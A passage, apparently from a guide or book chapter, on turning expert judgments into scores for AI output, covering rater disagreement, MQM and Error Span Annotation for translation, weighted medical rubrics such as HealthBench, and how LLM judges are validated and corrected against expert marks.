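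Using a single expert is sensible when the disagreement is about standards and the organisation is entitled to set them. Newspapers settle house style this way. If the editor-in-chief decides that articles should explain local government to newcomers, the last nine articles in the example are no longer in dispute, and developers have a consistent target.

Appointing one expert works less well when the disagreement is mostly random, because one expert's mistakes go straight into the score, while a panel's partly cancel out. It also hides how much the choice of expert matters. A company that hired only the strictest of the three psychiatrists would have concluded that nearly all its chatbot's replies failed on boundaries, while one that hired only the most lenient would have seen little wrong. A reasonable compromise is for several experts to mark a sample independently before one of them takes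 charge. That expert can then settle the disputed points and record the reasons, so that a successor can apply the same standard or openly change it.

### Reporting the spread

When experts hold different standards and nobody has the authority to choose between them, a team can report each expert's marks separately. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, reporting both marks is more informative than reporting an average of 3. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar case for medical benchmarks. If two out of five physicians accept an answer, a model that also accepts it agrees with a minority, which is different from making a mistake that no physician would make. Telling these cases apart requires more raters than most studies have. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two graders, so a disagreement was nearly always one against one.

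Teams should also report agreement for each criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotionally supportive replies. Kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem, and 0.40 for endorsing what the user had said. One overall figure would have hidden the low agreement on endorsement. Teams should also say whether they are comparing a new rater with one expert or with a panel's average. Agreement with an average is usually higher, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks.

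Some disagreements don't affect the decision. One of the four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* gave consistently higher scores than the others, and the raters often differed about single days. But they largely agreed on when a model's behavior had changed, which was what the researchers wanted to know. Similarly, a strict editor and a lenient one may give every article different marks and still prefer the same AI system. A team can check this by ranking the systems separately for each expert. If the rankings match, the team can choose a system without settling whose marks are right. Approving a system for use is harder, because that depends on whose standard is used to judge whether its work is good enough. For a discharge summary, I would let one clinician's serious safety concern trigger a review, even if the average mark was high.

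## How does a list of faults become a score?

A useful score has to reflect how much each fault matters, because a simple count can mislead even when experts agree on which faults a set of texts contains. Suppose one AI system makes 40 errors in 100 clinical notes and another makes 55. If the 40 include several wrong drug names and the 55 are mostly clumsy phrases, the second system is safer despite making more errors.

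Translators and physicians have developed the most detailed methods for turning a list of faults into a score. Translators mainly count points against a text for its errors. Physicians' rubrics also award points for what a good answer should contain, because the worst fault in medical advice is often an omission.

### Marking errors in translations

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) provides a standard list of translation errors that a team can shorten or extend. It came out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted MQM to news translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) and chose weights for the errors that later studies have reused.

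The rater reads the translation beside the original, one segment at a time, and highlights every error span. For each span the rater chooses a type, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, or sits in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. Raters can also record a personal preference as "neutral", which costs nothing. The score is then:

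segment score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A perfect segment scores 0. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25, the worst possible score.

In an invented example, a French office writes to an applicant, *Nous avons rejeté votre demande, mais vous disposez de deux mois pour faire appel* ("We have rejected your application, but you have two months to appeal"). A translation system produces "We have rejected your demand, but you have two months for to call."

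| Error span | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "call" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "demand" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| "for to" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |

The segment scores 7, and a stray space before the comma would raise that to 7.1. An applicant who trusted this sentence might phone the office and miss the deadline for an appeal, so it seems right that "call" counts more than the other two errors together. Unlike edit distance, these weights would also count a wrong drug name more heavily than the overlong closing of the French business letter.

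Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use this method to score ten translations of the same news texts in each of two language pairs. Most came from systems in a 2020 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, and people wrote the rest. The new scores changed the ranking considerably. One Chinese–English system fell from second place to ninth. In English–German, a human translation rose from last place to third. Its translators had paraphrased as freely as they could, and the competition's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had marked it down. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. Raters who must highlight an error before deducting points are less likely to mark a translation down just for being free.

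### How closely do translators agree?

Marking spans leaves plenty of room for disagreement because raters decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between trained experts in six language directions and calculated the same statistics for the English–German marks from 2020 for comparison.

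| Direction | Kappa, by segment | Alpha, by error span |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (2020) | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| English to Chinese | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Chinese to English | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| English to Russian | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Russian to English | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Chinese to Hindi | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Hindi to Chinese | 0.23 | 0.50 |

These experts had two rounds of training, and a second pair of experts then reviewed their marks. Yan and colleagues credit this procedure for the level of agreement, so raters working without it might agree less. The measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and describes both as significantly better than the agreement from simpler rating methods.

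Experts didn't agree more when asked for a plain verdict. Yan and colleagues first had six experts choose between a professional's translation and GPT-4's for 40 passages. Two experts picked the same winner 62% of the time on average, with pairs ranging from 50% to 82.5%. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

The totals also depend on who marks the errors. For *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues hired new MQM specialists to mark English–German translations from the 2023 competition. The original specialists had found 3.37 errors per segment, and the new group found 0.53. When the new group marked the same texts again two months later, only about 30% of their error spans overlapped with ones they had marked before. Yet the two groups agreed on which system was better in 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs. A single segment's score of 7 therefore means little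 unless one knows how strict the rater was, but averages over many segments can still rank systems reliably. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

### Error Span Annotation

Kocmi and colleagues wanted a method translators could use without training in MQM's categories. In Error Span Annotation, the rater highlights each error and calls it major or minor, but doesn't name its type. The rater then gives the whole segment a mark from 0 to 100, with the highlights still visible, and that mark is the score.

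They had two reasons for not adding up the errors. An MQM total grows with the length of the text, so a paragraph with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and an equally good paragraph twice as long gets 20. A single mistake can also produce several highlights. In one of their examples, a system chose the wrong German verb for "enter", which made the auxiliary verb wrong as well, and the rater marked both words.

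Error Span Annotation matched the original MQM ranking of the systems as often as the new MQM group did, and raters typically needed 34 seconds per segment instead of 49. The match got worse when the researchers calculated scores from the highlights instead of using the overall marks. Different raters' scores correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 under MQM, although the two MQM groups had used different software, which may have lowered their figure. Raters' agreement with their own earlier marks was better than under MQM on one correlation and worse on another.

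The simpler method doesn't record the type of each error. Developers learn that a system makes a major error in every other paragraph, but someone has to go back through the highlights to find out whether the errors are in terminology or grammar. The WMT competitions have used the two methods for different purposes. Since 2021, MQM has been the human standard in the task that tests automatic quality measures. The main contest between translation systems relied on plain 0–100 scores through 2023. In 2024, professional translators judged it using Error Span Annotation, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

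### How HealthBench adds up points

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is the largest attempt to turn physicians' standards into criteria. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, almost ten per conversation. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that the conversations are realistic but not real. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail.

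Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the calculation:

score = points for every criterion the answer meets ÷ all the positive points available

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The AI's answer recommends ice, gives a dose of ibuprofen, and mentions in the fifth paragraph that taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. An invented rubric might look like this.

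| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | Yes |
| Suggests a treatment other than a drug | +5 | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor about the knee | +5 | No |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen before mentioning the risk of bleeding | −6 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 of the 20 positive points, or 45%. If the penalties exceed the points earned, the score is zero, so a useless but harmless answer can get the same score as a dangerous one.

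### What later versions changed

Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how demanding the criteria are. OpenAI also published two selections from HealthBench. HealthBench Hard keeps 1,000 difficult conversations, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria, each validated by at least two physicians. OpenAI tested the same models on the full benchmark and both selections.

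| Model | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 96.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3% | 25.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

These models are old now, but the table shows how much the choice of benchmark subset matters. GPT-4o scored 0% or 89% depending on which subset OpenAI used. On the consensus criteria, the smaller GPT-5 thinking model overtook the larger one, and GPT-5 main overtook o3, though the margins are small.

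*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, starts from tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work, including writing and documentation. Three or more physicians wrote each rubric and settled their differences over three phases, which addresses some of the disagreement between physicians that researchers found in the original HealthBench. The team also made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as they were among the 15,079 candidates. This helps to separate strong models, but it means that a hospital can't use the scores to estimate how often its own staff would get a poor answer.

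Later in 2026, *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues) reran both benchmarks on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It dropped the original HealthBench from its collection because the models' scores were too close together, and kept HealthBench Professional with scores adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, a padded answer could gain points because it has more chances to meet a criterion.

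*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. A language model did most of the sorting, and people checked its work. The guidelines supported at least 86% of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. The other 150 criteria concerned matters such as formatting and asking for context. No guideline can confirm those, so rubric writers have to rely on practitioners' judgment for them, and craft-level complaints are often about the same kind of fault.

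### One complaint in three forms

A physician who reads the ibuprofen answer might say, "It buries the warning." A team could record this complaint as an error span, a yes-or-no criterion or a paired comparison.

| Form | What the rater does | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error span | Highlights the warning in the fifth paragraph and marks it "misplaced, major" | Where the fault is and how serious it is | Why the position matters |
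| Yes-or-no criterion | Checks whether the warning comes before any dose of ibuprofen | A standard that other people can apply | Degrees of failure, and faults that nobody foresaw |
| Paired comparison | Chooses between this answer and one with the warning at the top | The physician's judgment of the whole answer | The reason, and whether either answer is good enough |

A developer who saw only the highlight might think the physician wanted the sentence deleted, even though it is accurate and necessary. The label "misplaced" prevents that mistake, but the developer still wouldn't know where the sentence belongs.

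The criterion does specify where the warning should go, and it includes part of the reason, which is that a patient who finds the dose may stop reading. But an answer could open with "Some people may wish to be a little careful with ibuprofen and warfarin, which can occasionally cause bleeding" and pass, even though the physician would object that the warning was too weak. A warning in the second paragraph, just after the dose, would get the same failing score as one in the fifth.

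With the paired comparison, the physician can weigh the wording, the warning's position and everything else without explaining any of it. If moving the warning up made the answer needlessly frightening, the choice could reflect that too. However, the physician has to choose one answer even if neither is safe to give a patient. A team could start with comparisons to find out whether the position matters, then write a criterion for routine checks and keep some highlighted examples to show new raters what it means.

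### Writing a criterion that others can use

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that grade several qualities from those made of minimal yes-or-no statements. With the second kind, the rater decides whether the output meets each statement instead of how well, which leaves less to the rater's discretion if the statements are good. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, required each criterion to cover a single requirement, be clearly true or false of the output, and name the specific content it asks for. A second expert in the same field reviewed every set of criteria.

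"The warning is prominent and clearly worded" breaks the rule that each item should contain a single requirement. If the warning is at the top but vague, one rater will fail it for the wording and another will pass it for the position. Splitting the sentence in two removes that disagreement and lets developers see which part went wrong.

Raters can check a criterion such as "The warning comes before the dose" by reading the text. "The AI understands the danger" fails as a criterion because nobody can see understanding in a text. Raters could only guess whether "A patient would notice the warning" is true, and the team would have to show the text to patients to find out.

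A criterion should also be clear to someone who can't ask its author what it means. "The warning is not buried" depends on what the physician meant by "buried". *Health-SCORE* includes a reusable criterion that an answer should not recommend "inappropriate antibiotic use". A specialist could apply this criterion, but a layperson could not. As with a codebook, a second person can test a criterion by applying it without the author's help.

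*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of workplace problems, adds that criteria should require an explanation wherever a mention would be too easy. An answer that lists bleeding among twenty side effects of ibuprofen would meet "mentions bleeding" but not "explains that warfarin makes bleeding from ibuprofen more likely".

Strict rules can miss genuine faults that are hard to state this way. *Xpertbench* left out tasks whose evaluation depended on subjective preference. A newspaper that did the same might drop an editor's complaint that an article has no sense of direction and keep only the complaints about names and dates.

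### Where the weights come from

Freitag and colleagues chose MQM's weight of 5 for a major error by testing how different weights affected system rankings, not by measuring how much such errors harm readers. They fixed minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and repeatedly ranked the systems on resampled data. A weight of 5 best balanced a stable order with the ability to tell systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also compared sets of weights by the stability of the resulting rankings, and found MQM's 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors the most stable. But even a perfectly stable ranking can fail to reflect what readers mind.

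Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, on the same texts, system A makes 10 major and 60 minor errors, while system B makes 20 of each. If every error counts as one point, B ranks higher, with 40 penalty points to A's 70. If a major error counts as five points and a minor error as one, A ranks higher, with 110 points to B's 120.

| Weight of a major error | System A | System B | Better system |
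|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 80 | B |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 5 | 110 | 120 | A |
| 10 | 160 | 220 | A |

A publisher whose editors correct every translation might reasonably prefer B, which leaves them 40 errors to fix instead of 70. A company that publishes safety instructions without editing them should prefer A. Teams should therefore choose weights that suit how the translations will be used, and do so before they see which system wins. If a modest change in the weights reverses the ranking, they should report that too.

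Experts usually set a rubric's weights. In *Xpertbench*, experts gave each criterion between 1 and 10 points and also labelled it essential, important or optional. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians weighted HealthBench's criteria without clearly explaining why one counted more than another, and proposes deriving criteria from medical guidelines instead. That makes the reasons easier to trace, but guidelines won't determine how many points to deduct for a misplaced warning. Evaluators could also fit the weights to experts' overall marks, using the kind of equation that Goldberg applied to clinicians' judgments.

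The more criteria a rubric has on a topic, the more that topic can count towards the score. In the ibuprofen rubric, the warning is worth half of the positive points. If the author split the advice about seeing a doctor into three criteria of five points each, the total would rise to 30 and the warning's share would fall to a third, although nobody had decided it mattered less. In the benchmarks that Nie and colleagues collected, 52% of the criteria concerned medical accuracy and 9% concerned safety, so safety may count for little unless its criteria carry extra points.

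### When good parts make a bad whole

The main objection to all these methods is that a text can do well on most of its parts and still be unfit for use. Imagine a second answer to the patient with the sore knee. It calls ibuprofen a good choice, tells the patient to follow the packet, recommends ice, and says when to see a doctor, but it never mentions bleeding. Because it gives no dose, it avoids the penalty and scores 10 out of 20, or 50%, more than the 45% given to the answer that buried the warning. The author could add a penalty for calling ibuprofen safe, but only after thinking of that mistake.

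One task Maloo describes is to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away, has sued a former employer, and is the only person who knows how three critical systems work. The AI models wrote ordinary plans that looked competent, with goals such as taking part in code reviews. But if the engineer missed such a goal, he could claim that his colleagues had refused to cooperate, so the plan would have weakened the company's position in court.

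One reply is to collect a separate overall mark, as Error Span Annotation does. Kocmi and colleagues tested their raters by replacing part of some translations with random words. Raters using Error Span Annotation highlighted the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% under MQM. But their overall marks were lower for the damaged version in 86% of cases, while the MQM totals were worse in only 78%. The raters evidently took some faults into account in the overall mark without highlighting them. OpenAI also collects both kinds of judgment. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians' feedback on AI answers becomes rubric criteria and how, for one evaluation, a separate panel of physicians compared whole answers by models with answers by other physicians. However, an overall mark brings back the differences in standards that itemised marking is meant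 to reduce.

Mandatory criteria are a stricter solution, similar to the blockers that software maintainers set for FrontierCode. In *KWBench*, each task has five mandatory criteria, five that are good to have and five for an ideal answer. Failing any mandatory criterion means a score of zero. Otherwise:

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met

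Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models Maloo tested, met all the mandatory criteria in 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so a simple total would have given them a lot of credit.

This makes the score very sensitive to marking errors. If a rater judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, an answer that deserves to pass all five has only a 77% chance of doing so. It also gives whoever chooses the mandatory criteria great power. For *KWBench*, language models drafted the criteria and Maloo selected them, working from notes that practitioners had reviewed. A hospital should probably limit its mandatory criteria to a few faults that its clinicians agree are dangerous.

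Zheng and colleagues use a gentler threshold for their Chinese medical benchmark. On average, answers written by physicians met about 10 of a case's 30 criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 therefore gets nothing, and from there the credit rises evenly:

credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

An answer that meets 15 of the 30 criteria gets 29% instead of 50%, so a few scattered correct remarks don't earn much credit. But all the criteria count equally, so an answer can pass the threshold without giving the most important warning. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

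Another cause of the problem is that general criteria miss what is special about a case, which criteria written for each case can capture. "Gives appropriate safety advice" could apply to any medical answer, while "says that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding" fits this patient. About 42% of the criteria in Zheng's benchmark appear in only one case. Writing such criteria takes a lot of expert time (HealthBench took 11 months), and a hospital can't write a new rubric for every patient it discharges. It could use general criteria for everyday notes and save the case-specific ones for a fixed set of test cases.

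## Can a model stand in for the experts?

Someone still has to apply a finished rubric. To check every discharge summary for unexplained dose changes, a hospital would have to pay a clinician to read each one against the drug chart. An LLM judge could do this far more cheaply, and the hospital could run it again after every change to the software. But the judge is of little use unless its marks roughly match the clinician's.

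### Building a judge from expert marks

Suppose a clinician marks 200 AI-drafted summaries as pass or fail on this one criterion and writes a sentence or two about each. Hamel Husain calls this method critique shadowing. He prefers one expert's yes-or-no verdicts to scores from 1 to 5, and wants critiques detailed enough to use in the judge's instructions (Willison, 2024). A useful critique might read: "Fail. The summary lists warfarin at 3 mg but doesn't say that we cut it from 5 mg because of the antibiotic. The family doctor may put it back up."

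The team divides the marked summaries into three groups. The first group, only a handful, goes into the judge's prompt as examples, along with the codebook's definition and the list of risky medicines. The team uses the second group to see where the judge goes wrong and reword the instructions. It keeps the third group for a final test once the instructions are settled, because a judge adjusted to fit certain summaries may do worse on others. All the summaries about one patient should go into the same group. Otherwise the judge could do well on the final test by copying the clinician's verdict on an almost identical summary.

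The judge receives each new summary with the drug chart and gives a reason and a verdict. The prompt shouldn't mention who wrote the summary, to avoid attribution bias.

### Why overall agreement misleads

If 5 of 100 held-back summaries fail to explain a dose change, a judge that passes everything will agree with the clinician on 95 of them and be useless. Drupal's *Trusting your judges*, a guide from an open-source website project, therefore reports two rates, which in terms of faults are:

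share of faults caught = faulty outputs the judge flags ÷ all faulty outputs

share of sound outputs passed = sound outputs the judge passes ÷ all sound outputs

The expert decides which outputs are faulty. A judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs it passes. A judge that passes everything therefore has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity. The guide's threshold for trusting a judge is 90% on both rates, a rule of thumb from Husain and Shankar.

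A model judge can agree with experts most of the time and still miss most of the bad output. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 language models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If one piece of feedback in ten were wrong, a judge with those rates would still agree with an expert about 89% of the time.

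When faults are rare, a decent judge still raises many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and the judge catches 80% of faulty summaries and passes 90% of sound ones. It will flag 16 faulty summaries and 98 sound ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. Measuring the share of faults it catches is also slow, because a clinician would have to read about 2,500 summaries to find 50 faulty ones. A team can plant faults instead, as in the newsroom test, but planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones.

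### Correcting a measured fault rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how often a system goes wrong, provided the team knows the judge's two rates. The outputs it flags are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

flagged share = true fault rate × share of faults caught + (1 − true fault rate) × (1 − share of sound outputs passed)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

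true fault rate = (flagged share + share of sound outputs passed − 1) ÷ (share of faults caught + share of sound outputs passed − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge flags 30% of outputs, catches 80% of faulty ones and passes 90% of sound ones, the true fault rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 29%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 286 are faulty, and the judge flags about 229 of them along with about 71 sound ones.

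The correction makes little difference here only because the 57 missed faults nearly cancel out the 71 false alarms. If the developers improved the system and the judge then flagged 16% of its outputs, the corrected fault rate would be about 9%. That is a fall of more than two thirds, whereas the uncorrected figures would show a fall of about half.

The two rates are also estimates. If the team measured them on 50 faulty and 50 sound outputs, the margin of error around 29% would be roughly ten percentage points either way. With 200 of each, it would be about six. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound outputs, so the expert would do better to mark nearly two sound outputs for every faulty one. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten of each, to work out the best split. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of human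 marks to test whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if faults become more or less common, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. Those rates may change when the judge marks a different system. Suppose a team measures the rates on system A, whose true fault rate is 32%, and gets the 80% and 90% above. System B has a true fault rate of 40%, but its faults are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge will flag 30% of B's outputs, and the formula will put B's fault rate at 29%, so B will look better than A although it is worse.

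*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data, when language models judged two systems' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by the sum of the two rates minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small value is a useful warning sign because it greatly magnifies any mistake in the rates. One judge scored 0.38 on the first system's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Fiedler recommends measuring this value separately for each system before trusting a comparison.

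### Eight models on five clinical tasks

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) released GRAND-ROUNDS, 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by clinicians and AI models. Eight language models judged the same answers using the physicians' rubrics. The five tasks were diagnosing difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis, deciding how to manage a patient, writing a consultation note, and diagnosing emergency patients. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians, and how often physicians agreed with one another.

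| Judge | Journal cases | Reasoning | Management | Notes | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% | 55% | 17% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 43% | 44% | 46% | 75% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 53% | 54% | 62% | 63% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87% | 49% | 74% | 65% | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% | 46% | 72% | 76% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 28% | 84% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 68% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
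| GPT-5 | 87% | 30% | 71% | 75% | 87% |
| PrecepTron (trained on physicians' scores) | 92% | 61% | 80% | 81% | 91% |
| Physicians with one another | 92% | 67% | 95% | 77% | 88% |

Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale for the journal and emergency cases, or within 10% of the maximum for the other tasks. This is a generous standard. On reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower kappa than the physicians (0.80 versus 0.92), although its agreement rate was similar (68% versus 67%).

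None of the eight models matched the physicians on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on management, notes and emergency cases, and worst on reasoning. Adding the same number of points to all of a model's scores wouldn't fix this, because a model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. Claude gave the journal cases an average of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but gave the emergency cases 82%, compared with the physicians' 78%.

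Buckley and colleagues' own judge, PrecepTron, is a version of Qwen3 32B that they fine-tuned, adjusting its internal weights to bring its scores closer to the physicians'. Fine-tuning used between 2 and 46 cases per task and improved agreement on all five tasks. For reasoning, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Changing the prompt worked less reliably. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on the notes from 76% to 67%, and using a program that rewrites prompts lowered agreement on management from 72% to 63%. The researchers tried these prompt changes only on Qwen3 32B, and a stronger model might learn more from examples.

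Rare faults also cause a problem in fine-tuning. Most answers had high scores, so a model could agree with the physicians fairly often by giving high scores to everything. The researchers prevented this by repeating the low-scoring examples during training. Without the repetition, kappa on the notes was 0.51 instead of 0.72, though percentage agreement was similar. On the emergency cases, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after fine-tuning, even though percentage agreement rose.

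PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new marking by physicians, so a new AI system can be tested by an earlier panel's standards. But a judge trained on a panel's scores also learns the panel's habits. In one journal case, the correct diagnosis was a hole between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by treatment for an irregular heartbeat. Given only the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of the case, GPT-5 suggested three causes of a racing heart but did not mention the hole. PrecepTron still gave it full marks, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that the judge had picked up a physician's leniency.

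A judge also can't correct a weak rubric. GPT-5 got at least 80% of the points on four of five management questions after seeing at most 50 tokens of the case. For two of them, "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh" was enough, because the questions gave so much away.

### Can models write the criteria too?

People wrote the rubrics in the GRAND-ROUNDS study. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could write them. The study used 823 clinical encounters, 736 of them real, and an AI scribe called Hyperscribe. For each encounter, two clinicians independently compared three to five AI notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. An LLM judge then applied each clinician's criteria three times. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest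 score.

This is a good way to check that a rubric captures its author's overall verdict. A little over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Those rubrics separated the best note from the worst by a median of 83%, but the researchers had selected them for doing so, so that figure is weak evidence of how they would do on other notes.

OpenAI's o3 also wrote one rubric per encounter, but its rubrics did not have to pass the test. The LLM judge then used all three rubrics to rank ten notes from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The study compares criteria written by clinicians with criteria written by a model, and a model did all the marking. The table gives the median agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

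| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics clearly agreed better with each other than with o3's. For the last three, they agreed with o3's as well as with each other, or better. But by then the notes had improved so much that at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, and when most notes are nearly perfect, small differences decide their order. Agreement between the clinicians' rubrics fell, which made it easier for o3's to match.

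Shah and colleagues argue that this compression can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have lowered agreement with o3's rubrics, which instead rose slightly. They attribute the rise to the model writing better rubrics. That is hard to accept, since o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter and only the notes changed. Every rubric also had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating the patient's chart. If the later notes differed mainly on those two criteria, the rubrics would agree regardless of who wrote the other criteria.

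A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes to write and cost $29.50, while one written by o3 cost two cents. Shah and colleagues recommend using model-written rubrics for frequent routine checks and clinicians' rubrics as the standard for checking the model's. They also point out that two rubrics can give notes the same ranking while awarding points for different things. The clinicians said that a patient's emotions were among the hardest things to turn into criteria, which is a reason to keep clinicians involved. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

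### Marking errors in translations

Marking error spans is harder than giving a score, because the judge has to find the fault as well as recognise it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026) compared four language models with professional annotators. On its own collection of 70 language pairs, it calculated MQM scores from the marked errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators significantly better than they agreed with one another in 25 pairs, and significantly worse in 7. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better in 3 and worse in 55.

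Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks because 20 of its 25 wins were in language pairs that didn't include English, where the human annotators hardly agreed at all. For nearly every language pair, Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions, both among people and between people and models. With Error Span Annotation instead, Gemini did better than the humans in 8 comparisons and worse in 20.

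The next table shows agreement on individual errors in translations from a 2023 competition. Each figure is an F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators mark all the same errors, with overlapping spans, and 0 if they have none in common.

| Kind of error | Humans with one another | Best of the four models with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
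| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The models were about as good as people at finding major errors and mistranslations, but much worse at finding minor ones. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, because the best systems increasingly differ only in these errors. Even the professionals agreed little about awkward style, which a translator might complain about in the overlong closing of the French business letter.

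The models failed most clearly when scoring translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that is wrong for a reader who asked for Egyptian. The instructions required a score of zero for translations in the formal variety. The human annotators followed this rule and agreed closely with one another (alpha above 0.90), but the models gave high scores because the meaning was accurate. A model judge may ignore an explicit rule about what the reader needs if the text is good in other ways.

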